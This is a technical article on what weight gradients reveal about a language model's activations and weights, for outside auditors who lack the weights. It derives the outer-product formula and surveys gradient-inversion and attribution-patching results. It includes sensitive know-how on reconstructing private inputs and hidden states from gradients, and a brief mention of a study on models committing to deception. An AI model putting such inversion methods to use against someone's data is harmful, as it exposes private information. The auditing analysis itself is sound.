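# What per-example weight gradients reveal about a neural network's activations and weights

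## The weight gradient of a linear layer

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing a list of numbers through a series of layers, most of which mainly multiply the list by a matrix. The entries of these matrices are the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the network's outputs. The weight gradient is the matrix that guides this adjustment, and each of its entries is the rate at which the error changes as one weight changes.

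Developers compute weight gradients throughout training but normally show them to nobody. Auditing gives them a reason to consider sharing them. The companies behind the strongest language models keep the weights secret, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors cannot check such models properly if they see only inputs and outputs. An auditor might also ask for the model's activations, which are the vectors it computes along the way, and its weight gradients. For a single token of text, a weight gradient is the product of two vectors, one of which is an activation, and a person who has the product can often work out both vectors. So a developer deciding what to show an auditor has to know whether gradients reveal the activations, and whether either of them reveals the weights.

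### Deriving the outer product

A linear layer takes in a vector x, called the layer input, and returns the vector z = Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b is the bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds to every result. If x has n entries and z has m, then W has m rows and n columns, and the entry W_jk multiplies x_k and adds the product to z_j. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) gives a way to remember the order of the indices: the row number is where the weight goes to, and the column number is where it comes from.

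Between one linear layer and the next, the network applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry of the first layer's output. Without this function, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single one. A network's activations are all the vectors it computes between input and output, including the inputs to its layers. A language model computes these vectors for every token of a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary.

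To train the network, the developer picks a loss L, a single number that measures how far the output falls from a target. The gradient of L is the collection of its derivatives with respect to every weight and bias, and backpropagation is the standard way to compute it. The network first runs forwards, storing each layer's input, and arrives at L. The calculation then runs backwards from L, applying the chain rule one layer at a time. By the time it reaches a given linear layer it has produced a vector δ, whose entry δ_j = ∂L/∂z_j is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's j-th output. This vector is the error at that layer. (The name is traditional and a little unfortunate, since δ is a derivative and not a mistake.)

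Now take one output of the layer and write it in full:

z_j = W_j1 x_1 + W_j2 x_2 + … + W_jn x_n + b_j

The weight W_jk appears in z_j and in no other output. Within z_j it appears in one term, W_jk x_k, so ∂z_j/∂W_jk = x_k. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂W_jk = (∂L/∂z_j) · (∂z_j/∂W_jk) = δ_j x_k

Collect these numbers into a matrix G of the same shape as W, with δ_j x_k in row j and column k. That matrix is the outer product of the two vectors:

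G = δxᵀ

The bias b_j enters z_j with a coefficient of one, so its gradient ∂L/∂b_j equals the error δ_j.

The derivation does not depend on the loss or on what comes before or after the layer. Alasmary derives the formula for a small network with a squared-error loss. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for the layers of a transformer language model. They write vectors as rows, so their matrix is the transpose of G.

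The layer's own weights W do not appear on the right-hand side. They affect G only through δ, because changing W changes z and everything computed from it. W does appear in the derivative for the layer input, which is passed back to earlier layers. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) lists the three derivatives of a linear layer together, giving the outer product for the weights, δ for the bias, and Wᵀδ for the layer input. Backpropagation multiplies Wᵀδ entry by entry by the slope of the activation function to get the error of the layer below, a two-step rule that *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) states as a theorem. Errors in early layers therefore depend on the weights of all the layers above them.

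### Reading the vectors off the matrix

Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, that its input on some example is x = (1, 2, −1), and that the error there is δ = (0.5, −1). The weight gradient is then a multiplication table:

| | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| δ₂ = −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

We can check the entry in the first row and second column by hand. If W₁₂ rises by 0.01, the first output rises by 0.02, because x₂ is 2. The loss changes half as fast as the first output, so it rises by about 0.01. Dividing the change in loss by the change in weight gives 1, which matches the entry.

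Without the labels in the margins, the six numbers in the matrix still determine the line along which x lies, because the top row is x multiplied by 0.5 and the bottom row is x multiplied by −1. If the bias gradient, (0.5, −1), is also known, dividing the top row by 0.5 gives x exactly, (1, 2, −1). *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) uses this method in a general proof, dividing the gradient row of any output with nonzero error by that error. The method fails only when every entry of δ is zero, in which case G is also zero and contains no information about x.

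Without the bias gradient, the weight gradient determines the line along which each of x and δ lies, but not either vector's length or sign. The pair x = (2, 4, −2) and δ = (0.25, −0.5) produces the same six numbers, as does any other pair made by multiplying one vector by a nonzero factor, positive or negative, and dividing the other by it.

All this holds for one token. For a longer text, the gradient a developer ordinarily computes is the sum of one such table per token. Whether anyone can recover the individual tables from this sum is a separate problem.

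### The error at the output layer

There is one layer of a language model at which δ has a simple closed form, and it is the last. The output layer multiplies the final hidden state (the vector that the rest of the network has computed for the current token) by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The results are scores, or logits, z_v. The softmax function turns them into predicted probabilities for the next token:

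p_v = e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u)

The usual loss for language models is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct token t is −log p_t. Substituting the formula for p_t gives

L = −z_t + log Σ_u e^(z_u)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_v is e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u), which is p_v again. The first term contributes −1 when v is the target token and nothing otherwise. Hence

δ = p − e_t

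where e_t is the vector with a one at the target and zeros elsewhere. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives this derivation in a form that also covers soft targets: if the target is a whole probability distribution y, the error is p − y.

If the vocabulary has three tokens, the model predicts probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the second token is the target, the error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The entries always add up to zero, and only the target's entry can be negative. When the model assigns the target a probability close to 1, every entry is close to zero.

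An auditor who sees all the predicted probabilities can therefore compute the error at the output layer without seeing any gradient. This isn't possible one step further back, because the error there also depends on the secret output weights. On the backward pass, the output layer sends back the vector Wᵀ(p − e_t), a weighted sum of the rows of the output matrix W. Katz and colleagues point out that each row serves as the embedding of one vocabulary token, and that the target token's embedding dominates the sum, with a negative coefficient.

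### A transformer block

Between its first and last layers, a typical language model is a stack of near-identical transformer blocks. An ordinary block has two halves, and Jokar (2026) counts seven weight matrices in it in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of ways to compress such models.

The first half of the block is attention. The block normalises each token's hidden state by dividing the vector by its root-mean-square and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. Three matrices, W_q, W_k and W_v, turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The block compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses these to average the values. A fourth matrix, W_o, mixes the result, and the block adds the output to the original hidden state in a step called the residual sum.

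The second half of the block is the gated MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The block normalises again, then uses two matrices, W_gate and W_up, to produce two wider vectors. It applies a nonlinear function to W_gate's output and multiplies the result by W_up's output entry by entry. W_down then maps the product back to the original width, and a second residual sum adds it in.

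A backward pass through a block like this yields seven weight gradients, but the seven weight matrices have only four different inputs. W_q, W_k and W_v all multiply the same normalised vector, W_gate and W_up share a second one, and W_o and W_down each have their own input. The attention step has no weight gradient because, as Jokar stresses, comparing queries with keys and averaging values both multiply one activation by another and involve no stored matrix.

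In Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the hidden state has 4,096 entries and the wide vector inside the MLP has 14,336. One token's gradient for W_down therefore has about 58.7 million entries, all of which can be computed from the 18,432 entries that δ and x have together. By Jokar's count, the three MLP matrices hold 80.8% of the weights in the model's blocks.

Linear layers in transformers usually omit the bias b from the textbook form z = Wx + b. *GatedV* (2026) says of its baseline transformer that "All learned linear maps are bias-free," and *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes its bias-free gated MLP as standard. Without biases, activations are harder to recover from gradients, since the bias gradient determined the scale in the worked example. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023,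 including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, also normalise by the root-mean-square without subtracting the mean.

Not every block follows this plan. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls hybrid designs mainstream and gives Qwen3.5 as an example. For each layer of full attention, Qwen3.5 has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that needs less computation. The Gated DeltaNet layers still multiply activations by stored matrices, and G = δxᵀ still holds for each such matrix.

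### Kinds of access

Activation access lets an auditor read a model's internal vectors on inputs the auditor chooses. Changing those vectors during the computation requires write access. Gradient access lets the auditor obtain weight gradients on chosen inputs. The most informative version returns per-example gradients, each computed on a single input sequence rather than averaged over a batch. Anyone who has the weights has all of these kinds of access, since they can run the forward and backward passes themselves.

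People often say "the gradient" for both the input gradient and the weight gradient, but they are different. The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input, whereas the weight gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. For a bare linear layer, the derivative of z with respect to x is W, so an auditor who obtained the input gradient would have the secret matrix. The weight gradient of the same layer contains δ and x.

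Writers on auditing usually sort permissions into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count inner activations and output probabilities as grey-box, and reserve white-box for full access to weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class viewing activations as grey-box, and access to gradients and the ability to change internal states as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as full activations, weights and architecture, and does not mention gradients. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the white-box investigator has both the trained weights and the training data. An auditor with "white-box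 access" might therefore have a copy of the model or be unable to get one, depending on which definition the contract uses, so it is safer to name the specific permissions.

In the case considered here, an auditor sends a text of their choice to the developer, whose servers run the model on it and return activations or gradients. The developer keeps the weights. Casper and colleagues call the most permissive version of this arrangement "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. The closest existing example they give is OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which ran an algorithm on weights that the customer never saw. For auditors of frontier models, the arrangement was still mostly a proposal at the start of 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that January that evaluators rarely, if ever, received access to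 model internals.

Most of the experiments on what gradients reveal come from a different field, federated learning, in which many users train one model together. A server sends everyone the current weights, and each user computes a gradient on private data and sends back only that gradient. Geiping and colleagues showed that the server could often reconstruct the data from the gradient, and they recovered recognisable photographs from the gradients of deep image classifiers. An auditor has the reverse problem, knowing the input but not the weights.

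Because of this reversal, only some of the federated results carry over. For deep image networks, Geiping and colleagues searched for an image whose gradient pointed in the same direction as the observed one. Every step of that search required running the network, which an auditor without the weights cannot do. Dividing a row of G by the corresponding entry of δ requires no weights. The result is the layer's input, which is useful even to an auditor who already knows the text, because inputs deep inside the model depend on both the text and the secret weights.

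### Three views

Geiping and colleagues come close to saying that gradients contain the activations and more. They conclude that, for any classifier that ends in a fully connected layer, reconstructing the input from the weight gradient is strictly easier than reconstructing it from the activations that enter that last layer. The last layer's gradient already yields those activations, and the other layers' gradients add more information, including information about the errors below the output layer, which a forward pass alone does not supply.

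One objection is that gradients leave out information an auditor would want. The method for recovering x requires a nonzero error, and training pushes errors towards zero. Geiping and colleagues note that if a trained network has a zero gradient on two different inputs, no one can use the gradients to tell the inputs apart, however different their activations were. The scale of x is also uncertain when the layer has no bias, and the attention step has no weight gradient of its own.

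Activations may also reveal the weights, even without gradients. Casper and colleagues warn that withholding the weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to stop somebody from reconstructing a model. They give the example of an interface that returns the products of weights and activations, which may be enough to solve for the weights. Charnock and colleagues list reverse engineering among the risks of showing evaluators activations and gradients. If that risk applies to activations alone, a developer who shares them but withholds gradients has protected very little.

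## The case that gradients show the activations and more

For a single token, the case rests on dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching bias gradient, as in the worked example above. For any output k whose bias gradient is not zero,

x_l = (∂L/∂W_kl) / (∂L/∂b_k)

*Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) states this as a lemma that also covers layers without a bias. For those layers, the divisor is the derivative passed back from the next layer, multiplied by the slope of the activation function. A federated-learning server can compute that divisor because it has the weights, but an auditor can do so only at the output layer.

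Geiping and colleagues extend the division from one layer to a network. Their Proposition 3.1 covers a network in which a fully connected (linear) layer with a bias has only fully connected layers below it. If the error at each of these layers has at least one nonzero entry, the gradients determine the network's input uniquely. The proof works down from the layer with the bias. The bias gradient there is the error, and dividing the weight gradient by it gives the layer's input. Multiplying the error by Wᵀ gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that input. Because that input is the output of the layer below, this derivative is the error for the layer below, and the division can be repeated there.

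An auditor can take the first of these steps but not the second, because W is secret. This matters less because the auditor already knows the text fed into the network and can get each layer's input from that layer's own gradient, up to an unknown scale factor if the layer has no bias.

The claim that gradients are strictly easier to invert than internal representations rests on this proposition, since the last layer's gradient already yields the activations that enter that layer. The claim compares gradient inversion with earlier attempts to rebuild images from a middle layer's activations, which often recovered little more than the composition and main colours. Both tasks assume known weights, since rebuilding an image from activations means searching for one that the network would map to them. Only the division carries over to auditing, and it supports the narrower claim that a layer's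 gradient contains that layer's input. Activation access would cover every vector in the model, so a fair comparison has to go matrix by matrix.

An auditor can meet the condition that the error must not be zero more easily than a server can. In an appendix, Geiping and colleagues describe a dishonest server that swaps two rows of the classification layer, so that the user unknowingly computes the gradient for the wrong label. This makes the gradient larger and improves reconstruction from a trained network. An auditor can choose the wrong label directly, by computing the gradient for a next token to which the model assigns low probability.

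### What each matrix gives

Write a for the normalised hidden state that enters attention, c for the averaged values that W_o multiplies, n for the normalised hidden state that enters the MLP, and m for the wide vector that W_down multiplies. Inside the MLP, let g = W_gate n and u = W_up n. Finally, let f be the final hidden state, which the output layer multiplies. One token then contributes the following to each gradient:

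| Matrix | Layer input | Error: derivative of the loss with respect to |
|---|---|---|
| W_q | a | the token's query |
| W_k | a | the token's key |
| W_v | a | the token's value |
| W_o | c | the hidden state after attention |
| W_gate | n | g |
| W_up | n | u |
| W_down | m | the hidden state leaving the block |
| Output layer | f | the logits, which is p − e_t |

The entries for W_o and W_down follow from the residual sums. The block adds each matrix's output to the hidden state, so a small change in that output has the same effect on the loss as an equal change in the sum. The error at W_o is therefore the derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden state halfway through the block, and the error at W_down is the derivative with respect to the hidden state at the end.

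Matrices with the same input share the same unknown factor. If an auditor knows the length of a, the shared input to W_q, W_k and W_v, they can compute the errors at all three. A block therefore has four unknown factors instead of seven.

On a text that is exactly one token long, the gradients of W_q and W_k are zero. The softmax turns the only attention score into 1 whatever the query and key are, so the loss does not depend on them. The auditor loses no information about the input a, because W_v's gradient also contains it. The vector c is then the token's own value, so W_o's gradient contains the value too.

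On longer texts, each gradient is a sum over tokens, except at the top of the model when the loss covers only the prediction after the last token. Katz and colleagues note that the last block's MLP then receives an error from that token alone. Everything said here about single tokens therefore applies to the top of such a model even when the text is long.

### The output layer

The output layer's gradient is G = (p − e_t)fᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, e_t is the one-hot vector for the target token, and f is the final hidden state. Every row of G is a multiple of f, and every column is a multiple of the error p − e_t, which contains the predicted probability of every token, with 1 subtracted from the target's. The gradient therefore determines f and the error up to one scale factor, whose sign is known because only the target's entry in the error can be negative. Without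 that factor, the auditor can recover the relative probabilities of all the other tokens but not the probability of the target.

A second gradient on the same text, with a different target, supplies the missing factor. Changing the target does not change the forward pass, so p and f stay the same, and subtracting one gradient from the other leaves

(p − e_t)fᵀ − (p − e_t′)fᵀ = (e_t′ − e_t)fᵀ

Row t′ of this difference is f exactly. Suppose the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the final hidden state is (2, −1). With the second token as target, the first row of G is (1.4, −0.7). With the first token as target, it is (−0.6, 0.3). The difference is (2, −1). Dividing either gradient by f then gives the error, and from it all the probabilities. (Some models use the same matrix for the output layer and for the input embeddings, which adds further terms to the rows of tokens that occur in the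 text. Choosing targets that do not occur there avoids the problem.)

So at this layer, two gradients reveal at least as much as the activation does. They give the exact hidden state and the full next-token distribution, which nobody can compute from the hidden state without the output weights. Getting the distribution is a modest gain, since a developer could return the probabilities directly.

### Inside the gated MLP

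The vectors g and u are not inputs to any matrix, so no gradient in the table contains them directly. An auditor can still compute them, because three gradients give information about each pair (g_i, u_i).

The MLP forms its wide vector as m_i = s(g_i)·u_i, where s is the nonlinear function. In Llama models it is SiLU, s(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)). Let ε_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to m_i. The auditor cannot see ε_i, which depends on the secret matrix W_down. By the chain rule, the errors at the two matrices are

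δ_up,i = ε_i · s(g_i)

δ_gate,i = ε_i · s′(g_i) · u_i

Dividing the second by the first removes ε_i:

r_i = δ_gate,i / δ_up,i = u_i · s′(g_i) / s(g_i)

The auditor can compute r_i exactly even without biases. W_gate and W_up have the same input n, so dividing an entry in row i of one gradient by the matching entry of the other cancels n along with its unknown length. The gradient of W_down supplies m_i, and dividing that by r_i removes u_i:

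m_i / r_i = s(g_i)² / s′(g_i)

The right-hand side depends on g_i alone. The auditor solves for g_i and then gets u_i from m_i / s(g_i).

For SiLU the solution is not always unique. SiLU has a minimum near g = −1.28, where its slope changes sign. If m_i / r_i is negative, there is one solution, below −1.28. If it is positive, there are two, one above zero and one between −1.28 and zero. For example, a neuron with g = 1 and u = 2 has m = 1.46 and r = 2.54, so m / r is 0.58. Solving for g and u gives either the original pair or g = −0.87 and u = −5.7. The three gradients of a single token are not enough to determine which pair is correct.

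The method also needs the true scale of m. The gradient of a bias-free W_down gives m only up to a factor, and a wrong factor changes the result for every neuron. An auditor who took m to be twice its real length would compute g = 1.36 for this neuron instead of the correct value, 1. The developer could fix the scale for the whole layer by returning one number, either the length of m or any one of its nonzero entries. The division also fails for neurons where δ_up,i is zero, or where δ_gate,i is zero and r_i is therefore zero.

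### What errors add

Everything so far concerns vectors that an auditor with activation access could have read directly. Errors are different, since they come from the backward pass. The error at a layer predicts how the loss would respond to a small change Δz in the layer's output:

ΔL ≈ δ·Δz = δ_1Δz_1 + δ_2Δz_2 + …

If the error is δ = (0.5, −1), raising the second output by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.1. An activation shows that some information is present at a point in the network, and the error also indicates whether the model's answer depends on that information.

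Researchers usually use activation patching to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. They run the model on two prompts, such as one that asks which country Barcelona is in and one that asks the same about Beijing. They then repeat the first run with one component's activation copied from the second, and measure how much the answer changes. Each component requires its own forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind.

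Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with the first-order formula. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the derivative of the loss with respect to that component's activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. The method is useful for auditing. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of where in its reasoning a model commits to deceiving, uses it to rank attention heads by the estimated effect of swapping in activations from an honest continuation.

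Weight gradients alone do not quite provide what attribution patching needs. It multiplies an activation by the derivative at the same point in the network, whereas G pairs the vector that enters a matrix with the derivative for the vector that leaves it. For example, the auditor would have the derivative for a query but not the query itself. An auditor who also has activation access can read the missing vector. In the gated MLP, gradient access may be enough, since the method above recovers g and u and the gradients contain the derivatives for both. If the length of n is unknown, the resulting scores share an unknown factor, so an auditor could rank neurons within a layer but not compare scores across layers.

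The auditor can also choose, to some extent, what to differentiate. Researchers often measure a behaviour by the gap between two logits, such as those for "Spain" and "China". The cross-entropy losses for these two targets differ by exactly that gap, so subtracting their gradients, which gave f at the output layer, gives the gradient of the logit gap at every other layer.

### How accurate the predictions are

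Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several other shortcuts on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and attribution patching found the important components with the least compute. They also identified two ways it misses components. Sometimes a token's attention is saturated, so the softmax is flat and the gradient is close to zero, even though fully replacing the query or key would move the attention elsewhere. In other cases a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, and a small error in one of them makes the estimate far too small. Their improved variant recomputes the softmax exactly and repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's contribution removed.

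More recent measurements are less favorable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching for the five components with the largest true effects on each task. Across fourteen pairs of model and task, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The paper attributes most of this error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component. The component's own activation function is almost no use for predicting the error.

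To correct the estimate, they add the second-order term of the Taylor series, which takes one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the path between the two activations into five steps and correct each step. They report results on the names task, in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
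|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction removes nearly all of the error on some tasks but very little on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and increased the error. The correction also requires differentiating the gradient again, so an auditor could not compute it from ordinary weight gradients. The developer would have to offer it as a separate service.

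The size of the component also seems to matter. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and true effects for the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large and found a correlation of 0.006. The paper's own method raised this to 0.956 by replacing the derivatives with coefficients from a modified backward pass. That pass treats normalisation factors and attention weights as constants and splits credit equally between the two sides of a multiplicative gate. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The developer would also have to run this modified pass, because plain gradients do not contain its coefficients.

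*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that attribution patching is no more accurate on a version of GPT-2 Small without normalisation layers, although Nanda had suspected normalisation of causing much of the error. Good performance on one architecture also does not always carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots (r = 0.089).

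An auditor should therefore treat an error as a guide to where to look. Kramár and colleagues do this, ranking the components by estimated effect and then checking the top ones with real patches. This check catches components that the estimate overrated but not those that the estimate missed, and missing a component is the more worrying mistake in an audit.

### Reading errors as words

Katz and colleagues tried to interpret the errors using the logit lens. This method passes a hidden state from the middle of a model through the final normalisation and the output layer, as if the model had ended there. It ranks the vocabulary tokens, and the rankings often show how a prediction forms from layer to layer. They applied the same projection to errors at the second MLP matrix, the equivalent of W_down.

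One example uses the gradient that would teach GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". In most layers, the errors projected onto "Paris" with a negative sign, so it ranked last. This happens because the residual sums carry the vector sent back by the output layer down to every block, and the target's embedding dominates that vector. For an edit to Llama2-7B that changed the team Lionel Messi plays for to "Paris", the opposite end of the ranking showed "Barcelona", the model's original answer, and sometimes "Argentina".

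The lengths of the errors were also informative. In GPT2-xl, most tokens in a prompt had errors close to zero. Errors were large for the subject of the sentence in the early layers, and for the last token around the second quarter of the layers. From the lengths alone, an auditor could see which words and layers an answer depends on. Projecting the errors onto words requires the output matrix, which the auditor does not have, so the developer would have to do the projecting or the auditor would have to recover the matrix first. The projections are also hard to read in the early layers.

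From the same outer product, Katz and colleagues derive an account of how an MLP stores a new fact, which they call "imprint and shift". A training step of size η changes a weight matrix from W to W − ηδxᵀ. If the model then sees the same input again, the layer's output is

(W − ηδxᵀ)x = Wx − η‖x‖²δ

The imprint occurs in the first MLP matrix, where the step adds a positive or negative multiple of the input x to each neuron's weights, so the neuron responds more or less strongly when that input comes back. The shift occurs in the second matrix, where the step moves the output in the direction of −δ. This moves the output towards the target, because δ contains the target's embedding with a negative coefficient.

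They tested the account by editing facts without a backward pass. If the account is right, the target token's embedding should be a good substitute for the true error. For each fact, they ran GPT2-xl forward once, recorded the last token's input to the second MLP matrix in layer 35, and added to that matrix the outer product of this input and the embedding, scaled by a fixed step size. Over 1,000 facts, the edit succeeded 99.4% of the time, against 100% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer. It carried over to paraphrased prompts 41.6% of the time, against 46.1% for fine-tuning and 71.9% for ROME, a specialised editing method. Like fine-tuning, the edit also damaged related facts that should have stayed the same. Accuracy on those fell from 11.2% to 6.0%, compared with 10.9% after ROME.

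This result supports the interpretation of errors, but it slightly weakens the case for gradient access. Someone with the activations and the output matrix could have guessed the useful part of the error at that layer without a gradient, though an auditor without the output matrix could not.

### Measuring errors without gradients

There is a more general reply to the claim that gradients offer more than activations. An auditor who can change activations as well as read them can measure errors directly. They add a small number h to one entry of a layer's output, let the rest of the forward pass run, and see how the loss responds:

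δ_j ≈ (L(z_j + h) − L(z_j)) / h

This is the method of finite differences, which needs only write access and the loss, not a backward pass or the weights. On this view, read and write access together could provide everything that gradients contain about errors.

Measuring δ with forward passes takes far more computation than a backward pass. Each entry of δ takes one forward pass, and the unmodified run adds one more. In Llama-3-8B, measuring the error at one token takes 4,097 forward passes for the hidden state at one layer and 14,337 for the output of W_gate. The seven matrices of a block have 43,008 outputs in total (4,096 each for W_q, W_o and W_down, 1,024 each for W_k and W_v, and 14,336 each for W_gate and W_up), so measuring all their errors takes about 43,000 forward passes per token in each block, or about 1.4 million per token for all 32 blocks. A single backward pass, which takes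 roughly as much computation as two forward passes, computes all of these errors for every token in the text.

An auditor who can read g and u can avoid some of this work by measuring the derivative for m and calculating the errors at W_gate and W_up from the gated MLP's formulas. This reduces the count to 28,672 per block. Choosing h is still difficult. Models usually run at low numerical precision, so a very small change is lost in rounding, but a larger one is affected by the same curvature that makes attribution patching inaccurate.

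The comparison changes when the auditor has a specific question. A backward pass gives the derivative of one loss with respect to every activation. A forward pass with one modified activation gives the effect of that activation on every output, because the model returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary. So write access takes less compute when the auditor is testing a few activations against many possible answers. To find out what happens when one activation takes its value from another prompt, the auditor can make the full replacement, which is called activation patching, and get the exact effect that the gradient only estimates.

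The two kinds of access also work well together. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) estimate the effects of all the neurons in a layer from one backward pass, then measure 256 of them exactly. They found that most of the estimates for a given prompt are wrong in the same direction, so they take the median error in a small, representative part of the 256 and add it to every unmeasured estimate. They use the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimated effects. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

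On the names task, their method brought the total error below 1% of the total effect in 2.1 seconds per layer. Checking the largest estimates one by one took 2,416 exact measurements and 16.4 seconds to get there. For subject–verb agreement, 32 checks were enough, and the correction was not worth the extra computation. Corrections learned on one set of prompts and applied to others were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task.

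## The case that gradients leave out part of what activations show

An auditor who has only a weight gradient must calculate a layer's input, which an auditor with activation access can read directly. The calculation can fail or recover only part of the input. Some of the missing information is easy to recover, but some cannot be recovered from gradients at all.

### The unknown scale

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly, but Zhu and Blaschko (2020) point out in *R-GAP* that removing the biases disables this method. Most recent language models have no biases. Without them, the auditor knows x only up to a factor of unknown size and sign.

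The missing sign can matter more than the missing length. Auditors often use activations to train probes, which are linear classifiers that detect something like deception from a layer's input. Flipping the sign of x can reverse a probe's classification. The sign is certain only where x is the output of a function that never returns negative numbers, such as ReLU, which replaces them with zero.

Zhu and Blaschko found a substitute for the bias gradient, but it requires the weights. They multiply each entry of G by the corresponding weight and add up the results. The sum does not depend on how the scale is split between δ and x. For a classifier with two classes and a logistic loss, the sum is −μ/(1 + e^μ), where μ is the classifier's score for the correct class. Solving for μ fixes the scale, but sometimes there are two solutions. For example, scores of 1 and 1.6 both give about −0.27. Two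 different inputs can therefore have exactly the same gradients, and Zhu and Blaschko call such pairs "twin data".

Normalisation gives the auditor some help. Five of a block's seven matrices, and the output layer, multiply a vector that comes straight from a normalisation step. Dividing each entry x_i by its learned gain γ_i leaves a vector whose squared entries average 1:

(x₁/γ₁)² + (x₂/γ₂)² + … + (x_n/γ_n)² = n

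Suppose the gains are (2, 0.5) and the gradient shows that x is a multiple of (28, 1). Dividing by the gains gives (14, 2), whose squared entries average 100, so the auditor divides (28, 1) by 10 and gets x = (2.8, 0.1), or the same vector with its sign flipped. An auditor who assumed that both gains were 1 would get (1.41, 0.05), about half the true length.

The gains are secret too, and the auditor cannot work them out by using more texts, because each text adds one equation and one unknown length. If the developer reported the true length of x on enough different texts (4,096 for Llama-3-8B), the auditor could solve for the squared gains and would need no more lengths at that layer. This method does not work for W_o and W_down, because their inputs do not come from a normalisation step.

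At the output layer, the error p − e_t has entries that add up to zero, which looks like a constraint that might fix the scale. It does not, because multiplying every entry by c multiplies their sum by c, and the sum is still zero. In the three-token example, all of these readings fit the same gradient:

| Error | Probabilities | Final hidden state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, −0.4, 0.05) | (0.35, 0.6, 0.05) | (4, −2) | 0.51 |
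| (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (2, −1) | 1.61 |
| (0.84, −0.96, 0.12) | (0.84, 0.04, 0.12) | (1.67, −0.83) | 3.22 |

Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, prove a similar result for a federated-learning server that has the weights but does not know the target distribution. The target the server calculates sums to one whatever scale it tries. Requiring the entries to be non-negative only narrows the range of possible scales, so Wang, Liang and He had to add assumptions about what the targets look like.

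Recovering the hidden state is easier for an auditor, who chooses the target. The loss L is −log p_t, so if the developer returns L, the auditor can compute the target's entry in the error, e^(−L) − 1. Dividing the target's row of G by this entry gives the hidden state exactly. A second gradient with a different target also works, as the previous section showed.

A second target does not help at deeper layers. It changes δ but not x, and the auditor knows neither of the two errors, so the same unknown factor remains however many targets they try. The developer can most simply fix this by also returning δ, in place of the missing bias gradient. *SPEAR* (2024) describes a method for reconstructing whole batches of inputs that uses the bias gradient for the same purpose. The method first finds the directions of the errors, then solves for their lengths.

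### Zero errors

If δ is zero, G is zero whatever x is. This can happen in several ways.

In a layer followed by a ReLU, an output below zero has no effect on the rest of the network, so its error and its row of G are both zero. This rarely matters for one token, since one nonzero row is enough to find the direction of x, but it matters more when a gradient mixes many inputs. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, tried to reconstruct batches of images from a small network's gradients, and in one experiment ten or fewer units in the second layer were active. With 32 images, one of their methods had a perceptual error of 0.616, which fell to 0.037 with a leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope below zero. SiLU also has a nonzero slope below zero, except at its minimum. With an ordinary ReLU, the gradient also omits how far below zero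 each inactive output was, which the activations would show.

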